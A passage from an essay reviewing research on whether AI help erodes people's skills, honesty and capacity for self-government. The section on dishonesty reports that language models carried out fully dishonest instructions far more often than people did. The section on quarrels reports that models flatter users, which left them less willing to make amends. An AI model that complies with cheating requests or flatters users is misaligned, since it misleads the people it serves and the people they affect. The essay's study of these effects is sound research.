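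Nearly half of the improvement in the score came from one principle, formatting, which includes putting important points in bold. People can copy that after seeing it once. The solo practice also taught almost nothing, since people who had not practised at all scored 4.41. The AI tool therefore replaced an ineffective exercise, whereas the Turkish pupils who practised alone learned something that users of the ordinary chatbot did not.

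A second experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the tool with feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. The AI group's later letters scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those of the editors' group, but people choosing whom to interview had no preference between the two groups. The score measured how closely a letter followed the five principles, and the tool was built to follow them, which may explain the difference. In a third experiment, with 2,003 people, those who had only looked at a letter rewritten by AI improved as much as those who had practised with the tool.

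That last result fits poorly with step 1, the claim that people learn largely by practice. For this skill, people learned more from one good example than from a round of unaided practice. The result fits better with step 2, because an apprentice also learns by seeing good work. It gives the most support to critics of step 4, since an AI model can produce good examples for anyone who asks.

### Help that teaches and help that replaces learning

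Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma" (*AI Assistants Overassist*, 2026). The trials suggest some ways to tell which kind of help a learner is getting.

Some finished products show how somebody made them. A good cover letter does, more or less, but the answer to an algebra problem doesn't. For this reason, Lira and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to mathematics or programming. A repairs budget is more like the algebra answer, because it gives the cost of the roof but not the committee's reason for putting it second. An agent could show more of how it made the budget by including the quotations it rejected and the best case for doing the roof first.

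It also matters whether learners still do the part they will later have to do alone. The programmers who asked only about concepts wrote and repaired their own code. INSEAD Knowledge describes a study in which students who could use AI whenever they liked learned less and practised less. According to the article, AI help does harm when it removes the struggle with problems of the right difficulty, and people can use AI freely elsewhere.

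In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles and found that participants asked for it more often when it was cheaper. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overstated their ability. The researchers also estimated how much each person's ability had changed, and found larger gains among those who had reasoned more for themselves. However, they randomised the price, not how much people reasoned, so keener participants may have both tried harder and learned more.

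AI help may damage persistence as well as skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After having AI help, people did worse alone and were more likely to give up. Liu's team suspects that AI gets people used to immediate answers. If the effect outlasts the experiment, it might matter more to a committee than a lost skill would, because people can relearn a skill only if they keep trying. The old committee also needed persistence for its routine work, much of which was phoning contractors who did not call back.

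Learners are poor judges of how much they learn with AI. The Turkish pupils thought they had learned more than they had, while Lira's AI group learned more than the others without noticing. When Lira and colleagues described their first experiment to 150 other people, about 65% expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI. A committee's own impression is therefore weak evidence of whether its agent is teaching it anything.

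Designers may be able to help people delegate less to AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people passed less work to an assistant when feedback encouraged them to think about how they were using it. Unlike Russell's machine that refuses to help, this feedback leaves the choice with users, who can ignore it.

### Getting a machine to cheat

The trials described so far concern competence. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to responsibility in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Their main task was a test of honesty in which participants earned more for reporting a higher die roll. Some reported their own rolls, and others had a machine report for them.

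Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) describes two of the ways participants could instruct the machine, both of which let them cheat without spelling it out. They could choose biased examples for it to learn from or give it a general goal such as profit. Requests for cheating rose when people had these options, whether they chose to delegate or had to, so the rise was not just because dishonest people prefer to delegate. One participant told a machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

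The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a large language model or another person to carry out. People did not always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of a person, but the models were far more likely than people were to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

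Köbis's results make it less certain that giving the tenants' budget to an agent would stop a member from quietly putting his own staircase first. The member who writes the agent's instructions could tell it to favour "the most heavily used staircase", knowing that it is his. He wouldn't have to make the case to five colleagues, one of whom might object. The agent would prevent this kind of favouritism only if the other members read the instructions.

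The experiment supports part of Vallor's worry about moral skill, because delegation let people avoid having to decide to lie. It doesn't show that they were less honest afterwards, or that anyone learned dishonesty from them.

### Being told that one is right

People also ask AI for advice about their quarrels, and the advice tends to favour them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The Decoder reports an example in which someone asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

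Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a quarrel in which most people had blamed the narrator. They then saw an AI reply that either backed the narrator or didn't, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other experiment, 800 participants talked with an AI for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had set up the AI either to flatter them or not to.

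People who discussed their own quarrels with the flattering AI felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by 0.49 points, or about 10%. The effects were larger in the imaginary quarrels, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. In both experiments, people trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the version that Science published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 people, and reported that one conversation was enough to make people less willing to take responsibility.

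Being willing to answer for one's part in a quarrel is close to civic responsibility, so this study is more relevant to self-government than a programming quiz is. But participants only said what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. The study also compared two kinds of AI with each other, not with a friend's advice or no advice. A loyal friend might have flattered participants just as much, and an AI that didn't flatter might have done them more good than no advice at all. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which a company could change in its next model if it was willing to displease its customers.

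Two neighbours in the tenants' building who have fallen out over noise could each consult a chatbot and become more convinced that they are right. The committee, by contrast, heard such disputes with both neighbours in the room.

### Political knowledge and group statements

There is less evidence on civic tasks themselves, but the findings on political knowledge are mostly reassuring. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up something relevant to their vote. In a trial, 1,147 people then researched two political topics, such as immigration or climate change, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine.

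Chatbot users and search engine users both came to believe true statements more and false ones less. Doing research improved beliefs by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that by only 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users about 20. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found similar results in two American samples. People who used ChatGPT learned more about crime rates or vaccine safety than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

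In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to support whatever users already believed. It affected their beliefs no differently than ordinary GPT-4o did, which seems to conflict with the quarrel experiments. Perhaps flattery affects how people see their own conduct more than what they believe about crime rates. But ordinary GPT-4o already flatters people a good deal. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues did not compare their flattering model with one set up not to flatter.

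These trials show that people can look things up about as well with a chatbot as with a search engine. They don't test whether people can later judge a new claim without either tool.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the nearest thing to such a test, followed people over four weeks as they judged whether news was false. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during conversations with AI. But when they judged new items alone straight after using the AI, their accuracy had fallen by 15.3 points by the fourth week, mainly because they missed more false items. The paper suggests that they had become less watchful because they had come to trust the AI to check for them.

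Participants also judged items alone before talking to the AI, and those scores did not change significantly. This counts against interpreting the decline as deskilling, because a lasting loss of skill should have lowered those scores too. People may have relaxed for a while after each conversation and recovered before the next one. Even so, four weeks of being shown why particular stories were false did not make them better at spotting false stories on their own. To replace lost practice under step 4, AI would have to improve how well people judge without it.

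Research on voting advice relies on what users say they learned. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot that explains parties' positions mostly agreed that they understood politics better, with a median of five on a seven-point scale. Those who already liked AI or used it often were more likely to agree, which suggests that the answers partly measure enthusiasm for AI. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured changes in political knowledge after conversations with a chatbot and found that users' engagement mattered more than the explanations they received. This fits the pattern among the programmers, although engaged users may learn more from any source.

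*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes an influential study in which Tessler's team at Google DeepMind trained a language model, nicknamed the Habermas Machine, to mediate group discussions. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question such as a proposed tax. The machine drafts a statement that they might all accept, they criticise it, and the machine revises it. The study involved 5,734 people, and they preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups that used the machine were less divided afterwards, whereas groups that had only shared their opinions were not.

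Users of the machine still have to state a view and say what is wrong with a draft. But they write to the machine and not to each other, so nobody has to persuade a neighbour or learn when to give way. In the experiments on civic practice, speaking within a group was the feature with the best support. An earlier design, tested in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), kept more of this exchange between people. Participants argued with each other online while an AI suggested better ways to phrase their messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The conversations improved, and so did people's commitment to treating opponents fairly.

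Neither study tested whether people could afterwards reach agreement or argue more considerately without the machine. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure participants' own abilities after AI-assisted deliberation or AI voting advice, though one may exist outside the better-known work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* says that researchers have done little to evaluate even how well such tools perform.

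### From an hour to a generation

The Turkish pupils had six hours of sessions, the programmers about one, and the cover-letter writers a few minutes. Nobody has followed the participants for a year. The effects could grow over time, because a pupil who misses the basics falls behind in what depends on them. They could also fade once people notice the problem. A pupil who fails an exam after a term of copying has good reason to work differently next term, but a trial that ends with the exam can't show whether she does.

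Civic judgement also differs from the skills in these trials. A quiz about Trio has right answers, but experienced committee members can disagree about whether the lift should come before the roof. Committee members also learn much of what they know from each other over years, and Shen and Tamkin note that their study did not compare AI with help from a person. The editors in Lira's experiment come closest to experienced colleagues, but they sent written comments and never worked beside the learner. These experiments are therefore relevant to steps 3 and 4 but hardly to step 2. Every participant also lived among many people who had learned without AI, and a later generation might not.

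*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap in the evidence. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but show only what they did with AI, not what they learned. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

Many of the trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Results that depend on the quality of the model go out of date fastest. Chatbots now usually search the web and search engines offer AI summaries, so Luettgau's two groups would be hard to tell apart today. Companies decide how much their models flatter people or go along with dishonest requests, so results on these behaviours could improve or worsen with any release. Findings about how people respond to easy help should last longer, and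 the 2026 experiments on puzzles, mathematics and reading found effects in the same direction as the Turkish one.

Better machines could make the loss of learning larger or smaller. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that do a whole task than they did from the chat assistant, partly because some programmers spent minutes working out what to ask the assistant, which made them think. But better models also produce better examples, and the cover-letter writers learned from examples.

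A longer, observational study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The study found no such pattern among users linked to the leading international student contests, which don't allow AI. It suggests that those contests select for people who use AI alongside practice, not as a substitute for it.

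If Mill was right about motivation, the contests may also make people practise harder, because a programmer with a contest coming up knows she will have to manage without AI. A committee member faces no such test unless the other tenants make her defend the budget at the annual meeting without AI help.

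## Observations of people who already rely on machines

Outside experiments, people rarely find out what they can do without a machine until somebody takes it away. This has happened in some workplaces, including clinics that switched off their AI on certain days and an accounting firm that stopped using a program in order to simplify its IT. None of the workers were doing civic work, but some had relied on machines for years.

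### Doctors on days without AI

Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' unaided detection rates at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors still did some examinations unaided after the software arrived because a trial at the clinics kept it off on some days.

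The fall in unaided detection mentioned earlier, from 28.4% to 22.4%, comes from 795 examinations before and 648 after. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

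The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists instead. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and doctors with 74% more work may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and they didn't know why more than a third of patients were examined. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, which often happens by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

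The result is harder to interpret because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with AI, less than the 28.4% they had found unaided a few months earlier. Randomised trials suggest that AI raises detection by about eight points, so with similar patients the rate should have been well above 28.4%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors had got so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and suggest that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it have already come to rely on it.

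In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had thirteen Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the percentage of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
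|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) | 27.2% (AI removed) | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' results hardly changed. The less experienced ones found more polyps with AI, but after the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, the group's detection rate without AI was about the same afterwards as it had been before. Pedersen and colleagues think the fall in the Polish doctors' rate may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. That would fit the experiment on false news, in which people did worse right after using AI but showed no lasting decline.

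However, the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss. For experienced doctors, the margin of error around the later unaided rate runs from roughly 23% to 31%, so a fall almost as large as the Polish one is possible. For the less experienced doctors, the first and last phases were about seventeen months apart on average. If they would normally have improved in that time, their flat result could be a sign of never-skilling. The trial can't settle this because it had no group that trained without AI. An earlier study that Pedersen's team cites found that trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, so the less experienced doctors might not have improved much even without AI.

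Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, an arrangement similar to the Polish one, but unaided detection didn't decline. Doctors with high detection rates at the start continued to improve without AI. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

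Taken together, these studies leave it open whether experienced doctors lose any skill. If they do, the loss may well be temporary.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel and to deciding which growths matter. This is the hope that people will move on to higher skills, which some pilots seemed to support. Nobody has measured whether the Polish doctors shifted their attention in this way. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

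### An accounting firm that found out late

The clearest account of a lost skill is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of a northern European accounting firm with nearly a thousand employees. Some of its accountants tracked clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. This meant calculating each asset's yearly loss in value under separate accounting and tax rules, which are hard to reconcile. From 2008 a specialised program did the calculations and produced the tax report. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general system that had no such function, because they wanted the whole firm on one platform. The accountants had to return to spreadsheets, and experienced staff found they no longer knew how to do the job.

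Accountants stopped following the program's calculations and keeping up with the tax rules, partly because it had worked almost perfectly for seven years. They sent its reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. One of them, whom the researchers call Amy, said that "you give up thinking about things for yourself". The managers who scrapped the program didn't realise how dependent on it their staff had become.

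Both kinds of loss seem to have happened in the same office. Sue, who had been at the firm for fifteen years, had known the work well before the program arrived but later felt unsure how to do it. Amy and another colleague joined at about the time the firm introduced the program and never learned the finer points as thoroughly as Sue had.

The firm had taken sensible precautions. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One accountant went on outside courses and trained the others, but Amy recalled tuning out because the software already dealt with the details. The accountant who had trained them resigned soon after the managers scrapped the program, taking much of the remaining expertise. A small reserve of trained people might be enough to protect a society against bad government, but it is not much use if it consists of one person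 who can leave.

The others relearned the work by doing it. One said that checking the figures in Excel was painstaking but made the whole process clear. Meanwhile, according to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the firm's clients had major problems.

This supports step 3, because the program removed the occasions for learning even though the firm tried to preserve the skill. It also counts against training sessions and explanations on request, two possible substitutes under step 4. Neither worked while the accountants didn't need the knowledge, as we would expect from Mill's claim about motivation.

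The evidence is one case, based on 25 interviews with 16 people, three of them from outside the firm. The researchers didn't test anyone's skills. The new system would have slowed down even a fully competent accountant, so the staff may have blamed lost skill for some of the extra work that the system caused. The researchers chose to study skill loss there because they came across it during interviews about something else, so a firm that dropped its software without trouble would probably not have become a case study.

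### Trainees who mostly watch

A machine can keep newcomers from learning even if it makes no decisions. Matthew Beane reported an example in *Shadow Learning* (2019), for which he observed traditional and robotic surgery at five sites over two years and interviewed people at thirteen leading American teaching hospitals.

In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second person's help. A trainee begins by holding things out of the way and gradually does more of the operation. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon control all the main instruments from a console. Trainees are slower and make more mistakes, so the surgeon has good reason to keep the controls. Many trainees have therefore spent most of their time in robotic operations watching.

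Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, and they learned largely outside the approved training. They specialised early at the expense of their general education and rehearsed with videos and simulators. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, which broke the hospitals' norms and may have put patients at risk.

The robot removed the need for a helper, though the surgeon still made all the judgements and lost no skill. The same thing could happen to the tenants' committee if its experienced treasurer used an AI agent to do all the work that newcomers used to do. She would remain excellent at the job, but nobody would learn it from her.

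For step 4, Beane's trainees show that substitutes can exist and still reach few people. But the trainees who found them may also have been the most talented, and some of the others might have struggled in open surgery too. Hospitals have since had time to improve simulators and let trainees share the controls from a second console, so a higher proportion may learn now.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

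Many people worry that AI will remove the jobs in which young people learn. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have tracked this in American payroll records. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement of workers in general. In their original paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. They suggested that AI replaces the textbook knowledge graduates bring more easily than the tacit knowledge people pick up at work.

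Other explanations are possible. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. American interest rates began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive. In the 2025 paper, the Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect all its staff equally. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms. These results make the alternatives less likely, though a firm could still have cut junior programmers for its own reasons, such as moving their work abroad.

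Even if AI caused the whole gap, young people might not be learning less. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer might manage a shop instead, and learn more about handling complaints than she would have as a programmer. People may have learned very little in some of the lost jobs. The juniors who remain may also get more of their senior colleagues' time.

Learning can also suffer without any drop in employment. Beane's trainees all had posts, so employment figures would have shown nothing wrong. In Ide's model, every novice keeps a job after automation, but skill still grows more slowly because half of them work for less skilled experts.

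To study learning, researchers would need to know whom beginners work beside, which tasks they do and what they can later do alone. Office jobs also give people practice in writing letters and planning meetings, which are useful skills for self-government, so young people who can't get these jobs may miss some of that practice. Payroll records can't show whether they get it elsewhere.

### Handing over a judgement

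Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have searched records of what people type to chatbots for signs that they are handing over their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to grade about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. An example of the second is a user who asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts Claude's verdict.

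The model flagged a serious risk of distorted value judgements in only about one conversation in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Milder cases were more common, at roughly one in 50 to one in 70 conversations for each type. Rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that users tended to rate these conversations favourably.

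A rate of one in 2,100 would still produce nearly 5,000 cases on a service with ten million conversations a day, but it is low enough to count against the idea that chatbot users already hand over their values routinely. The grading model could have missed cases or flagged false ones, although the researchers checked it against human judgements. The records also don't show what people would have done without a chatbot, and some might have adopted a friend's verdict with just as little thought.

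In a conversation with an AI, the user at least has to describe the problem. People who use AI agents may have less to do, because the agent works through many steps and only occasionally asks for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users agree to so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, some of it is self-reported, and the researchers argue for better design more than they measure the problem. Still, the behaviour they describe resembles that of a committee approving an agent's budget in ten minutes.

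Surveys measure political attitudes more directly, but the results depend a lot on the question. In 2021, IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June 2025, most said that AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. The two surveys covered different countries and years, and the European question may have appealed to people who wanted fewer politicians. In surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project in 2025, people in many countries trusted their chatbots more than their elected representatives. They may have had little trust in their representatives, and people can trust a chatbot's answers without wanting it to pass laws.

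In politics, people mostly consult AI, as British voters did when they looked things up with a chatbot before the 2024 election. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. Albania went further that year and named an AI system, Diella, as its minister for public procurement, but the decree made the prime minister responsible for it.

So people may be willing to delegate more to machines than they do now. But they may also delegate more than they say they would, since someone who tells a pollster that AI should stay out of government might still copy a chatbot's list of candidates onto the ballot. Surveys can't detect that, and the ballot is secret.

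Governments are also trying out AI in consultations and citizens' assemblies. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* analyses fifty cases, of which 32 were pilots or one-off projects and most were local. Few citizens can have lost much practice in self-government because of these projects so far.

The OECD is more worried about what could come next. Officials who rely too heavily on AI may fail to notice when it misreads what citizens have written. AI-drafted consensus statements may present a middle option and leave out minority views. Companies already use AI "personae" for market research, and the OECD thinks it highly plausible that similar tools will soon simulate citizens. Governments might then decide that they no longer need to consult real citizens, who would lose the occasion to take part. The report doesn't measure how much participants learned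 in any of the fifty cases.

It also warns that doing nothing has drawbacks. Some governments give up on consultations they can't afford, and AI might make those consultations possible by doing part of the work. Step 3 would then not hold for the people involved, because delegation would have given them a new chance to learn.

### Reserving practice for people

Airlines have dealt with automation for decades, and they try to maintain pilots' skills in two main ways. Pilots return regularly to simulators, where they practise emergencies and have to pass checks. Regulators also encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors.

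Some evidence suggests that regular practice maintains manual flying skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately by hand than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul routes, so something other than practice could explain the difference.

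Pilots' mental skills may be more at risk than their ability to fly by hand, though. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various kinds of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If committees are similar, members who practise filling in the budget sheet may keep that skill and still forget how to tell when a contractor's story doesn't make sense.

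In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The Polish clinics already had something like these periods, since their doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period of the study. If the fall in detection was real, working unaided nearly half the time was not enough to prevent it, at least in the first three months, and otherwise the study gives no reason to prescribe the practice. Planned sessions with feedback might do better than ordinary days when the software happens to be off, but nobody has tested this.

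Switching the AI off could also harm patients. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it during the same months, so they would miss adenomas in about three more patients for every hundred examined without AI. Using the average from randomised trials, the number would be about eight. The experienced Norwegians did no better with AI, so their patients would lose nothing if they practised without it. The harm from practising unaided to keep a skill therefore depends on how much the machine improves results, and it will grow as machines improve.

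*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents should divide work, proposes giving some tasks to people even when a machine could do them more efficiently, so that people keep the ability to do them. This is only a proposal, but it has an advantage over drills. Somebody needs the result of the task, so the person doing it has a reason to take it seriously, as Elster's jurors must also have.

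Their paper also lists task features that could help with the choice, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. On those criteria, the tenants could let newcomers choose the paint for the stairwell and keep the agent involved in decisions about the lift's brakes. But good judgement matters most in decisions about the brakes, and a committee may not acquire it if its members only practise by choosing paint.

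It also matters who assigns the work. Tomašev and colleagues note that software already assigns jobs to drivers and delivery workers, and that researchers have linked such systems to stress and worse working conditions. A committee that waits for its agent to tell it when to practise lets the agent make one more decision. As with Russell's machine that refuses to help, the arrangement would support self-government better if the tenants set the timetable.

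Suppose they decide to draw up the budget by hand every third autumn and leave the other two to the agent. The old routine took 180 hours a year, so they would still save 120 hours a year on average. Because members serve for three years, each would get one turn, but everybody who had worked on one manual budget would have left before the next, and all six would be beginners.

Doing it every second autumn would cut the saving to 90 hours a year. Two of the six members would then have been through it before, but in their first autumn, when newcomers mostly watch. Airlines don't have this problem, because a pilot may fly for thirty years and needs practice mainly to keep the skills she already has. A committee with short terms also has to pass the skill on, so it would need to practise more often than every second autumn, let members serve longer, or invite former members back to help.
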